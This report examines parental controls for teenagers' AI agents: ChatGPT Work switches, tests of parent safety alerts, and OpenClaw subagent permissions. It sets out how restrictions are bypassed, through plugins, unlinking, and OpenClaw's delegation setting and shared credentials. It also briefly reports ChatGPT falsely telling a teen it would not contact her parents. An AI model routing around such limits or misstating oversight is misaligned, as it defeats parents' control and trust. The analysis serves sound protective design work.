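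The age limit of the connected service may matter more. Many 15-year-olds have a Gmail account to connect. Another plugin trades on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which has long required customers to be 18, so a teenager should not have her own account to link. If she links her father's account, OpenAI cannot cancel or reverse a trade, and disconnecting the plugin does not cancel trades it has already submitted.

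Work can also run without anyone present. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, its scheduled tasks can repeat a job every week or start one when something happens, and they can use connected apps and the browser. On the $20 plan and above, a new Gmail message can trigger a task. OpenAI's help pages don't specify whether teen accounts have this feature. If they do, a 14-year-old could have Work prepare an answer to every email that arrives while he is in class. Where task sharing is available, users can send each other a link to a scheduled task. The recipient gets the instructions but needs her own accounts and permissions. A pupil could send the whole class a task for finishing the weekly quiz.

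ChatGPT Work lets its user approve important actions, so on a teen account the teenager gives the approval. In the desktop app, Work can open local files with the user's permission, and on a family computer those might include the parents' tax returns.

### The settings and their gaps

The table covers the settings that affect what the agent can do, along with study mode, which affects schoolwork.

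| Setting | What a parent can block or change | What stays open | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex network access | Connections to online services by code that Work runs | Search, plugins, apps and the cloud browser | On |
| Cloud browser | Work's use of its built-in browser | Search, plugins, apps, and connections made by code | On |
| Quiet hours | All use of ChatGPT, including Work, at set times | All other hours; OpenAI does not specify what happens to a job already running | Off |
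| Image generation | Creating and editing images, including in Work | Everything else Work does | On |
| Health | The Health feature and its connected data | General health questions and other plugins | On where available |
| Study mode and study hours | Whether new chats start in a mode that gives hints | Access to ChatGPT, and conversations inside projects | Off |

The first switch's name is confusing because Codex is OpenAI's separate agent for programmers, but the switch controls code that runs in Work. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* describes the switch as controlling whether Work itself can connect to public websites and other online services. A parent who relied on that description would think that turning the switch off takes the agent offline.

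Engadget also tells parents they "can probably ignore" both switches for now, because its writer can't see most teenagers using Work. That may be right, but the guide's readers include parents whose teenagers do use Work, and the switches are meant for those parents.

Parents have no setting for purchases, messages or the number of tasks running at once. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), which announced the original controls, listed no agent settings. That November the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tested those controls with a simulated teen account, and Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* names in-chat purchases among the gaps. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) rightly cautions that the test came before the teen version and doesn't show how the current product performs. A teenager's agent can't use ChatGPT Wallet,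 but parents still can't let Work browse shops while blocking it from placing orders.

Parents can't limit the number of tasks. The closest thing to a limit is the plan's usage allowance, which exists to control OpenAI's costs. Parents can't remove a single plugin either. If a mother wants Gmail disconnected, she has to persuade her son to do it or use quiet hours to block all of ChatGPT. Even a switch that turned off Work would not block plugins, because ordinary chats can use them too, according to OpenAI's *Getting started*.

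OpenAI gives employers and schools much finer controls. The administrator of a company's ChatGPT workspace can turn off Work in the cloud and on the desktop separately, disable individual plugins, and review which actions a connected app may take. Some administrators can also decide whether members may create tasks triggered by events. OpenAI has evidently solved much of the technical problem already. Few parents would want controls designed for an office of 500 people, but families don't have a simpler version.

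### Turning off one switch

Suppose a mother has read about the Japanese break-ins and turns off Codex network access on her 15-year-old son's account. Her son, who has already connected his Gmail, then asks Work to find every animal shelter within 30 miles, check which ones accept volunteers under 16, and write to those that do.

Work first writes a short program to download the websites of 40 shelters. The program can't connect, so the agent searches the web instead, opens the sites one by one in the cloud browser and notes their rules in a spreadsheet. Eleven shelters take younger volunteers. Two have a contact form, which Work fills in through the browser, and it prepares emails to the other nine with the Gmail plugin. The approval prompt appears on the boy's own screen, he taps "yes", and by lunchtime eleven organizations he has never dealt with have his name, age and free afternoons.

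The switch worked as OpenAI describes. It mostly limits speed and volume. A program can send dozens of requests a second, as in the attack on the Japanese internet cafes, while an agent clicking through a browser may manage a few pages a minute. The switch is therefore a sensible precaution against the kind of break-in the mother had read about, but her son could still ask ChatGPT for the program and run it on his own laptop, roughly as the suspect in that case did.

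If she also turns off the cloud browser, her son's agent can't fill in the two contact forms, but it still sends the nine emails. She could reasonably have expected either switch to stop the agent from writing to strangers.

### Linking and unlinking

Both switches work only while the teenager's account is linked to a parent's. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, by phone number or email, and the other has to accept it, so a teenager can prevent the link by ignoring a parent's invitation. She can link to only one parent, so if her parents are separated, only one of them can change her settings.

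Either side can end the link at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI notifies the parent, who immediately loses control of the settings and stops receiving safety notifications. OpenAI says that unlinking lifts a parent's block on Health, and it presumably lifts the blocks on Work too. A teenager who finds the cloud browser switched off could unlink, use it that night and face a parent's questions the next morning. Expecting those questions may be enough to deter a 13-year-old with an attentive parent. It is a much weaker deterrent for a 17-year-old, or if the parent seldom reads email from OpenAI.

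A good reason to let teenagers unlink their accounts is that some parents use controls to punish or isolate a child. Google used to let children end supervision of their accounts once they turned 13, but in January 2026, after public criticism, it began requiring a parent's approval. That rule keeps protections in place for more teenagers, but it also keeps some under the supervision of a parent they need privacy from. OpenAI could instead keep the old settings for three days after a teenager asks to unlink, which would give the family time to talk and still let the teenager leave.

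OpenAI warns that some changes to the switches take effect only in new conversations, while existing ones keep their earlier settings. A parent who turns off the browser because of something Work is doing may therefore not stop that job. Zhu also found delayed enforcement in the 2025 controls. The safest course is to stop the job itself and check the list of scheduled tasks.

Parents can also change some settings by asking ChatGPT in a conversation and then tapping "Allow". A child with a parent's unlocked phone can do the same.

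A teenager who has never linked her account to a parent's still gets the content limits of the teen version but no parent settings, so OpenAI's defaults apply to her agent. OpenAI says that if a link ended because it mistook a teenager for an adult, the parent may have to link again even after the teenager has proved her age.

### Family Link and Ask to Buy

Google and Apple have long let parents approve or refuse individual actions. Family Link, Google's free app for supervising a child's Google account, gives parents little more than an on-off switch for the chatbot Gemini, according to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Family Link offers finer control over purchases. A parent can require approval for everything a child gets from the Google Play store, for paid items only, or for purchases inside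 apps. The child's request goes to the parent's phone, or the parent can enter a password on the child's device.

Apple's Ask to Buy works in much the same way and is on by default for children under 13. A request expires if a parent doesn't answer within about a day, so silence counts as a refusal. That is a good rule for agents too, since an agent can send a request at any hour and waiting doesn't harm it.

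Google's and Apple's controls let a parent approve a $3 game and refuse $99 worth of virtual gems, while OpenAI's switches would make the parent allow or block the whole browser. But Google's and Apple's controls cover only purchases in their own stores. An agent that orders trainers from a resale site in a cloud browser uses neither company's checkout, so the parent receives no request.

They were also designed to control spending rather than messages, though since 2025 Apple has let parents require a child to ask before texting a new phone number. Apple also lets other companies build similar requests into their apps. If Work used such a system, the animal lover's mother would receive a request to contact eleven shelters, ideally as one list with the text of the message. She could approve it in a minute, and perhaps ask her son to leave the afternoons he is free out of the message.

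### Few parents use the controls they have

Much of the research on the design of parental controls predates AI chatbots. In *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017), Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues examined 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety. They found 42 kinds of feature, which appeared 382 times across the apps, and sorted them by whether they helped parents control teenagers or helped teenagers manage risks themselves. Parental control accounted for 89% and self-regulation for 11%. The 89% consisted mainly of monitoring (44%) and restriction (43%), according to WGBH's *To keep teens safe online they need to learn to manage risk* (2017). Features that helped parents and teenagers talk about online life made up less than 1%, and so did features that helped teenagers resist an impulse.

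The count shows which features developers built but not which of them made anyone safer. It is also dated. *Protection or punishment?* (2021) reports a similar search from 2020, in which only 27 of the 58 apps analyzed had been on the 2017 list. The comparison is still useful for ChatGPT, which has a somewhat better balance in chat. Teenagers can set their own study hours, for example, and the app reminds them to take breaks. For Work, parents get two blocking switches, but teenagers get no comparable tool for managing their own use.

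Earlier findings on whether controls work are mixed. Wisniewski and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which technical restrictions had no significant effect on children's exposure to explicit content, and a 2009 study in which control software cut the odds of seeing unwanted sexual material by 65%. Both studies concerned home computers, and we can infer little from web filters about switches that limit an agent.

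Take-up of parental controls has been low for years. In a 2016 Pew survey that the same paper cites, 39% of parents used control software on home computers and 16% used parental controls on their teenager's phone. Take-up of linked accounts may be lower still. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that around 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or about 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's.

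Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, argue from experience with social media that parental controls fail most families because people "don't understand or adopt them". They also ask how many teenagers' ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's, a figure OpenAI had not published when the teen version launched. The rate may be higher than Snapchat's 2%, since parents who have read about chatbots and self-harm have a strong reason to want the alerts. But even at ten times Snapchat's rate, 80% of teenagers would have no linked parent, so the default settings matter far more than the switches parents get.

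### What parents and teenagers want from AI

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 exchanges between a child and a chatbot, each consisting of one question and one answer. A language model wrote the exchanges, and four other parents helped select realistic ones. In one, a child asks whether she can climb onto the roof to see the stars better. Most parents wanted an alert when their child raised a sensitive topic. They also wanted controls that changed with the child's age, and they wanted the chatbot to ask what a child meant when the intention was unclear. Because the parents were reacting to short, invented exchanges, the study shows what they think they want, but not whether they would tolerate the alerts after receiving them for a month.

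In the main study of *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Mohi and colleagues, 2025), eight parents and 13 child development specialists reviewed excerpts from real conversations that young people had donated from the companion platform Character.AI. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, while the specialists looked for patterns over time. Parents wanted broad oversight, but the specialists preferred to involve adults only in a crisis.

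Agents change that disagreement a little, because a single payment or message with a home address can do harm immediately, while one flirtatious sentence from a chatbot may mean nothing. The parents' approach therefore suits an agent's serious actions better than it suits conversation. The specialists' approach is still better for the reading an agent does along the way, since a parent can learn very little from a single odd web page.

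In a third study, *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) worked with 13 pairs of one parent and one child aged 13 to 15, first in separate interviews and then in two-hour joint sessions. The families imagined several agents with separate jobs, such as running the household, tutoring, and listening to problems, and wanted limits on what information the agents could share with each other. The children wanted to help decide what information reached their parents. In one family's plan, the agent would alert the mother if her child bought beer through her shopping account.

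The sessions asked people to imagine agents that would protect a household a few years from now, but their wish for separate agents still applies to an agent that a teenager directs. To alert the mother about beer, the agent has to share one purchase with her, not what the teenager told the same system about a quarrel with a friend.

### Controls that would suit an agent

All three studies concern chatbots or imagined agents, so any design for a real agent is partly guesswork. But the weaknesses of the current switches suggest where to start.

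OpenAI's switches control the agent's technical connections, such as code and the browser, but parents care about what the agent does. An agent can email a stranger through a plugin, a web form or a program, so a setting called "write to new people" would have to cover all three. This is fairly easy for plugins, because OpenAI already distinguishes actions that read from actions that write. It is harder in a browser, where the software must distinguish a contact form from a search box and will sometimes get it wrong. Still, a setting that catches most messages would be more useful to parents than one that blocks an entire type of connection.

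Few parents are likely to link accounts, so the default should be cautious for acts that are hard to undo. Turning everything off would be too cautious, because young programmers need code that can connect to the internet. OpenAI's launch announcement describes Crystal Yang, a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to help develop audio games for blind students, which have reached 200,000 users. The company has an obvious interest in telling such stories, and this one doesn't mention Work. Reading and searching could be on from the start, with extra checks on spending, contacting strangers and sending large numbers of requests to one site.

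Those checks have to be rare. If the shelter job took 60 actions, 49 might be searches and page visits that no parent needs to see. The other 11 could go to the mother as one request. If a teenager's account isn't linked to a parent's, there is no parent to ask, so the software would have to give him a chance to reconsider. It could hold any message addressed to more than five people for ten minutes, with a button to cancel, which is a kind of help with impulses that hardly any app offered in 2017. The 13-year-old who wanted his whole class to know what Sam had done might have used that button, and no parent would have had to read the message.

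The right settings also depend on age. The following is one possible arrangement for a linked account, which nobody has tested.

| What the agent does | At 13 | At 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and reads public pages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Runs code that connects to the internet | A parent turns it on for a project | Allowed, with a cap on requests to any one site |
| Writes to people the teenager knows | The teenager reviews each message | The teenager reviews; the software holds large batches for ten minutes |
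| Writes to someone new | A parent approves the list | The teenager approves |
| Buys something | A parent approves each order | Allowed up to a monthly cap |
| Repeats a task on a schedule | One task, which expires after a week | Several, which expire after a month |

Some 13-year-olds are more careful than some 16-year-olds, so parents should be able to loosen a setting earlier or later than scheduled. The software should still loosen the settings on each birthday unless the parent objects. Otherwise, if a parent set up the account and forgot about it, a 17-year-old applying for summer jobs would still need permission for every email.

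## Tests of whether ChatGPT's alerts reach parents

OpenAI's safety notifications are on by default for parents who link accounts. In autumn 2026, two groups tested these notifications by having people pose as teenagers in ordinary chats, and most of the linked parent accounts received none.

### How a warning reaches a parent

OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be in danger. If the concern is self-harm or disordered eating, specially trained reviewers decide whether it is serious enough to tell the parent. OpenAI says alerts about violence may follow a different process. The parent gets an email, text or push notification that briefly describes the type of concern and, where available, lists sources of support. The alert doesn't include any of the conversation, and the parent can't see the teenager's chats or activity.

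A warning can fail at any of these stages. The software may not flag the conversation, the reviewer may judge it harmless, or the parent may not read the email until the next day. An outside tester sees only whether a message arrived, so they can't tell which stage failed.

OpenAI has said that it accepts some false alarms in order to warn parents in time. It wrote that it would rather alert a parent than "stay silent", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

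### More than a dozen new accounts and no alerts

The larger test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They used the accounts to play four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two with eating disorders. Each had a backstory, a set of opening disclosures and instructions for how the conversation should get worse. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

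The institute also sent a much larger set of prompts through accounts that it used for weeks. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Accounts | What testers sent | Alerts | Time until the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts | One conversation each, up to an hour long | 0 | None arrived |
| One 13-year-old's account, before the teen version launched | 990 prompts, 541 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
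| One 13-year-old's account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of which called for a crisis resource | 2 | Within an hour of testing on each topic |

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline from the last row. That figure makes this account's alerts look worse than they were, because a parent doesn't need 251 messages. One alert concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, so a real parent would have learned of both dangers. But neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and OpenAI sent no more alerts as the sensitive conversations continued.

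The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded from differences between new and long-used accounts that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversation rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework gets little protection the first time she mentions suicide. The institute found that similar disclosures in some mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

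Even when no alert arrived, ChatGPT usually didn't help with the harm. It generally refused to give methods of self-harm, and it turned down sexual and romantic roleplay. It was less reliable at pointing teenagers to help. On the 201 mental health prompts that the institute used both before and after the launch, the share of answers naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share advising teenagers to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen version may not have caused either change.

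OpenAI replied that its own larger-scale data show more hotline information reaching users under 18 over the period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true, since the institute repeated a fixed set of prompts and OpenAI was describing its users' actual conversations.

### How far the linking delay explains the result

OpenAI's main objection is that many of the tests of alerts took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A representative told Tech Times UK that the delay happens only once, while the company checks the adult's identity, and that OpenAI has committed to sending later alerts in under an hour. The check is useful because an alert about a suicidal teenager could do great harm if it went to a stranger posing as her parent.

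The institute checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), the institute's own account of the work, also reports failures "well beyond that window".

OpenAI's reply therefore explains some of the missing alerts, but not all. How many it leaves unexplained depends on how many accounts had been linked for long enough, which the institute hasn't said. If there were 12 and none produced an alert, the true miss rate for such conversations is probably above 74%. If there were only five, it could be as low as 48%. The accounts for the two characters with eating disorders count only if the testers used them after 10 September, when OpenAI switched on alerts for disordered eating.

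The delay also affects families, since a father who links accounts after his daughter says something frightening at dinner may get no alerts that evening, when he most needs them. OpenAI's help page did not mention the waiting period until after the institute's test.

### Four parents in four countries

A second test, described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, avoided the problem by leaving the linked accounts alone for at least a day before asking any questions. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group known until this year as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, set up one pair of accounts each for the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, and registered each teenager as 13. Between 13 and 16 October, its researchers asked the same 30 questions from each teenager's account, starting a new conversation for each question. The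 questions were about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

The British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts had received nothing when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test ended. No parent account received an alert about eating disorders.

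Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the center's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". The four parents received three alerts in total for 120 questions, so the claim is fair if each question counts as a case. But two of the four received at least one alert, which makes the claim misleading if a case means a family.

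Two misses among four accounts give only a very rough idea of how often alerts fail. By the usual 95% standard, the result is consistent with a true miss rate from about 7% to 93%. If the true rate were 7%, two or more misses among four accounts would still happen about one time in 40, as would two or fewer misses if it were 93%. With 50 misses among 100 accounts, the range would have been about 40% to 60%.

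The split between Europe and North America may also be due to chance. If two of the four accounts received alerts at random, they would be the two European ones one time in six.

However, even a few accounts can disprove a general rule. The two missed alerts in the American and Canadian tests show that the linking delay isn't the only reason parents don't get alerts, unless linking can take more than a day. The British and Irish alerts count against the institute's theory, because those accounts didn't have weeks of sensitive history and their parents still got a warning within 15 minutes. Perhaps the wording of a disclosure matters more than either group assumed, or different reviewers make different decisions. A reviewer could also have suspected a test, since few 13-year-olds ask 30 such questions in separate chats over four days.

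Neither group measured false alarms, so a system that alerted every parent would have scored perfectly on both tests. To measure them, testers would have to pose as teenagers who are writing an essay about a poet's suicide or asking how to help a friend, and count how many of their parents got a warning.

### An earlier test, and accounts that ChatGPT takes for adults

The Family Online Safety Institute tested the first controls in November 2025 and found delayed settings and a gap in the handling of in-chat purchases. TechRepublic also lists weaknesses in age checks and exposure to risky content among the findings.

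Parents can't get alerts for an account that OpenAI treats as an adult's. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, and testers then used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, sometimes giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers but never moved an account to the teen version.

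OpenAI told Fried that age prediction can take up to two weeks, and users get some extra content protections in the meantime. A seven-day test therefore can't rule out that the system would have worked later. But two weeks is a long time to treat someone as an adult after she has said she is 13, especially if her subscription plan includes an agent.

### Which alerts cover ChatGPT Work

None of these tests gave an agent a task. The 2025 test took place eight months before ChatGPT Work came out, and the center used free accounts, which don't include Work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's published examples come from ordinary chats. What parents are told about an agent's work therefore has to be inferred from OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI's help page leaves agents out of several of them.

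| What a linked parent may hear about | Ordinary chat | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A serious self-harm concern | Yes | Not excluded, but not confirmed |
| Signs of disordered eating | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT ends a conversation over possible violence | Yes, as OpenAI introduces it | No |
| OpenAI temporarily suspends the account over possible violence | Yes, as OpenAI introduces it | No |
| OpenAI permanently closes the account over violence | Yes | Not excluded, but not confirmed |
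| A purchase, a message to a stranger or an attempted break-in | No such alert | No such alert |

The same exclusions apply to Codex. OpenAI specifies which alerts don't cover Work and Codex, and it lists no such exclusion for self-harm alerts, so those presumably cover both. Even if they do, parents can't tell whether the software checks only what the teenager types or also the pages and files the agent opens.

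Suppose a 15-year-old with an eating disorder asks Work to keep a spreadsheet of everything she eats and to suggest a lower target each week. Work may well refuse, because ChatGPT's other protections still apply. If it doesn't, her mother will get no alert about disordered eating, although the same request in an ordinary chat might have produced one. The girl might choose Work because it is better at spreadsheets, not to avoid detection.

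The last row of the table shows a bigger gap. Safety notifications were designed for teenagers who say something worrying to a chatbot, but an agent can cause trouble even when nobody has said anything worrying. The boy whose agent gave his name, age and free afternoons to eleven animal shelters would not have set off any of these alerts. OpenAI also lists no notice to parents when it closes an account over hacking.

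### Why parents shouldn't simply see everything

Few parents would read a full record of the agent's work, though it would in theory fill these gaps. If a teenager gives an agent five jobs a day and each takes 60 actions, the log grows by 9,000 entries a month. At two seconds an entry, reading a month's log would take five hours, and the entry that mattered might look like any other web address.

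Software could search the log and warn the parent, but an agent's actions are weaker evidence about a child than her own words. If a girl asks her agent for help with an essay on Sylvia Plath, it might open 15 pages about suicide that she didn't choose. An alert based on those pages would frighten her mother and embarrass the girl, and after two or three such mistakes the mother might ignore a correct one.

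A full log would also damage trust, as researchers have already found with constant monitoring. It would affect other families too, because friends who email a teenager never agreed to let the teenager's parents read their messages.

In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old's linked account that it wouldn't contact her parents, although notifications were on. A teenager who relies on that promise and then learns that her mother received an alert may never confide in ChatGPT or her mother again. It would be better for ChatGPT to explain in advance which concerns might reach a parent.

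Alerting a parent is dangerous for some teenagers. One of the institute's invented characters, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father, and her mother is dead. She tells ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The institute counted the lack of alerts from her accounts as a failure, and someone certainly needed to know that she was suicidal. But her father was the wrong person to tell, and a more sensitive alert system would have told him sooner.

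OpenAI could adapt its existing Trusted Contact feature for Amara. The feature lets an adult choose one person whom the company may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A version for teenagers could let Amara name an aunt or a school counselor. OpenAI would have to check that the person is a suitable adult, since a teenager might name a friend of the same age or someone who is exploiting her. These checks are slow, but OpenAI already checks the identity of parents who link accounts.

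### Showing kinds of action without the conversation

As a compromise, parents could see what kinds of things the agent did but not the conversation. OpenAI quotes Vidhya Ramalingam, whose organization Moonshot works to prevent online violence, as saying that an alert should come "with a route to more context". She was talking about serious threats, but the idea suits agents well, because money, recipients and numbers of requests are easy to count, and parents can often spot a problem from them without reading the conversation.

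A weekly summary for the parent of a 15-year-old might look like this.

| Kind of action | What the parent sees | What the parent doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to websites | 140 pages, mostly for school and shopping | Addresses and searches |
| Spending | $23 at one clothes shop | The item |
| Messages | 27 people in five minutes, all existing contacts | Names and text |
| Automated requests | 4,000 to one site in an hour | The code and the teenager's instructions |

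The third row roughly matches what the agent did for the boy who wanted his class to know about Sam. His mother wouldn't learn what he had written, but 27 messages in five minutes would be reason enough to ask him. The fourth row might have worried the parents of a boy who was attacking a website, but it could also describe a harmless programming project. The summary would not reveal a single cruel message to a classmate, because that would look like any other message to a friend.

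Even categories can reveal private information about a teenager. If the summary named recipients, it could reveal that a girl had written to a lawyer, a clinic or a support group for gay teenagers. It should therefore show how many recipients there are and whether they are new, but not who they are. It should also leave out helplines and child-protection services, just as British phone bills leave out calls to Childline, a helpline for children.

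Spending is harder to hide, since the parent may see the same shop on a card statement. Showing parents each shop is reasonable at 13, while a monthly total would usually be enough at 16. Teenagers of any age should be able to see the summary their parents receive, so they know what it reveals and can point out mistakes.

The technology for a weekly parent's summary is largely available. OpenAI is introducing a view that shows a dot's adult owner what the dot has done, and a parent's summary would need only part of that information. But a weekly summary arrives too late to stop a payment or a message, so it can't replace an approval prompt for actions that are hard to undo. It also reaches only parents who have linked their accounts. Torney and Radesky warned before the autumn tests that unreliable alerts "may give parents a false sense of safety", and a summary that missed something important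 could do the same.

There seems to be no published test of whether parents would read such summaries or act on them. A company could run one with a few hundred families. It would add an invented warning sign, such as messages to a dozen strangers, to one week's summary and count how many parents asked about it. The families would have to agree beforehand, and the teenagers would need to know that some entries were false. If hardly anyone had noticed by the third week, the company would need to send fewer summaries or make the unusual entries stand out.

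## OpenClaw, an agent system a teenager can run at home

OpenClaw is a free program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. Its source code is public, and anyone may download, change and share it. OpenAI can offer parental settings and alerts for ChatGPT because it runs the agent and holds the teenager's account. OpenClaw has no company account through which a parent could change settings or receive alerts.

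*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw works. Its gateway runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. When the user sends a message, the gateway adds the chat history and a list of permitted tools, then sends everything to a language model, usually on a company's servers. The model picks an action, such as running a command, and the gateway carries it out on the computer. A teenager on the school bus can therefore start a task on a computer at home by sending it a message.

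Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of code and written instructions for particular tasks. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, anyone with an account on the code-sharing site GitHub can publish a skill in OpenClaw's library, ClawHub. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add more skills by itself. OpenClaw can also start subagents, which work in the background and by default report to the agent that started them (OpenClaw, *Sub-agents*).

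Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in late November 2025. He renamed it twice in January, first because Anthropic complained that "Clawdbot" infringed its trademark. The project collected 196,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes, in under three months (Willison, 2026). Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a nonprofit foundation now looks after the program.

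OpenClaw is also getting easier to install. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, simplified the setup, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). In October, *Zero to Agent in 30 Minutes* (Smith, 2026) offered readers a working personal assistant in half an hour. The documentation for OpenClaw's October release, *v2026.10.1*, links to installation guides for machines ranging from rented servers to the Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer.

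### What a teenager needs, and who could learn his age

| What he needs | Who could learn his age | Why they may not |
|---|---|---|
| A computer or a rented server | The parent who sets up the computer; the hosting company | OpenClaw needs no account, and a hosting company may see only a parent's card |
| A model key | The model company, from the account's birth date or an ID check | The key may belong to a parent or a friend |
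| A downloadable model, instead of a key | Nobody outside the home | It needs no account once it is on the computer |
| A messaging app | The app's company | It may know his age, but not what the agent does on his computer |
| Skills | Nobody, if he only downloads them | ClawHub needs to know only which skill he wants |

A model key is a secret code that a program sends with each request so the model company knows which account to charge. As of early 2026, Anthropic and Google required people who used their models through a key to be at least 18. OpenAI's consumer terms set the minimum age at 13, but separate business terms covered its keys.

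Model companies can enforce such rules when someone opens an account, but the key contains no information about the user's age. If a father creates a key and his son pastes it into OpenClaw, the son's requests look like the father's. In 2025 OpenAI began asking for a government ID before unlocking some advanced models for use through a key. The ID would reveal the age of a 15-year-old who applied in his own name, but OpenAI checks only the account holder, and only once. No large provider appears to publish how many keys it has closed because a minor held them.

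Running an agent on an API key can be expensive. Anton Zimin built an OpenClaw routine that ran every five minutes to turn emails into to-do list entries. According to ClawBeat's *I Was Right About OpenClaw* (2026), an AI-generated summary of his article, it would have cost about $260 a month with a cheap model and over $1,100 with an expensive one. Each run would have cost only 3 to 13 cents, but the agent would have run 8,640 times a month.

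With a downloadable model, the teenager pays only for electricity, and no company sees his requests. The model may still refuse some requests, but people publish altered versions that refuse much less. The strongest downloadable models need hardware that few families own, and Zimin found that a small model struggled to use tools.

A weak model can still do harm, however. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) describes an October test in which an agent with a small model on a Mac mini could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. A Chinese university's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that small and old models are especially prone to mistakes such as deleting important data. A teenager who can't afford a good model may therefore cause more accidental harm, though less deliberate harm.

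### A 15-year-old who installed it for others

There is very little evidence about minors who use OpenClaw. The best-known case is a 15-year-old who earned about $30,000 in three weeks by setting it up for other people, according to the entrepreneur Andrew Warner, who interviewed him. He found clients through posts on X and referrals because he was still in school. According to MyClaw, a vendor's newsletter, he began by helping classmates and later built automation systems and trading bots. Both accounts rest on the same interview, and neither includes records of his income.

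Parents brought children to an OpenClaw evening in Xiamen, China, where the organizers expected 30 people and 200 came, according to the newspaper article *突然爆火的AI“龙虾”* (2026). The article doesn't say whether any of the children went on to use the program.

Nobody seems to have surveyed minors about running agents on their own computers. The few available stories tend to be about unusual successes, so we can't tell from them how many teenagers gave up on the installation or lost files. Still, the 15-year-old evidently learned to maintain software and deal with customers, which is a good reason not to treat every young user as a danger.

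### When a restriction doesn't reach the helper

Suppose a mother sets up OpenClaw with two agents for her 14-year-old daughter. The first talks to the girl about homework. The second, a helper, runs programs, including a mail program with its own login to the family mailbox. The mother doesn't want the system to send email at her daughter's request. One evening the girl types, "Tell my teacher I can't come tomorrow."

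The first agent cannot send email, so it asks the helper to do it. Whether the message goes out depends on where the mother put her rule.

| Where the rule is | What the helper can do | Does the email go out? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the first agent's instructions | Anything its own settings allow | Probably, if the first agent passes on the task without the rule |
| A block on the first agent's tools | The block also applies to the helper for this job | No |
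| The same block, with an exception for the helper | Run the mail program | Yes |
| A block on running programs anywhere in the installation | Only work that needs no programs | No |

The second row shows OpenClaw's default. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy*, a subagent normally gets no tools that its requester's settings deny. The third row uses an optional setting, "delegateToolsTo", which lets a restricted agent hand work to a named agent that has the missing tools. This is sensible because an agent that reads messages from strangers shouldn't run code, but may need a programmer agent to do so. But if the programmer agent can also reach the mailbox, the mother has reopened the route she meant to close.

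By default, agents outside a sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer) can message other agents' existing sessions, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. The inheritance rule concerns subagents, so she shouldn't assume it covers a message to a helper that is already running. Separate agents may also share credentials, because every agent can fall back on shared login profiles and no setting isolates an agent from them, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*.

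Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, has a simpler rule in its own agent program. According to its documentation, subagents inherit the safety mode of the session that started them. A parent would find that easier to predict, although the mode applies only to actions the software checks. The surest way to protect the mother's mailbox is not to log in to it on that computer.

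By default, OpenClaw allows five levels of subagents and five active ones under each agent. In theory, this permits 3,905 subagents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), though only eight run at once. If a mother tests her rule on one subagent, she has tested only a small part of what the system can start.

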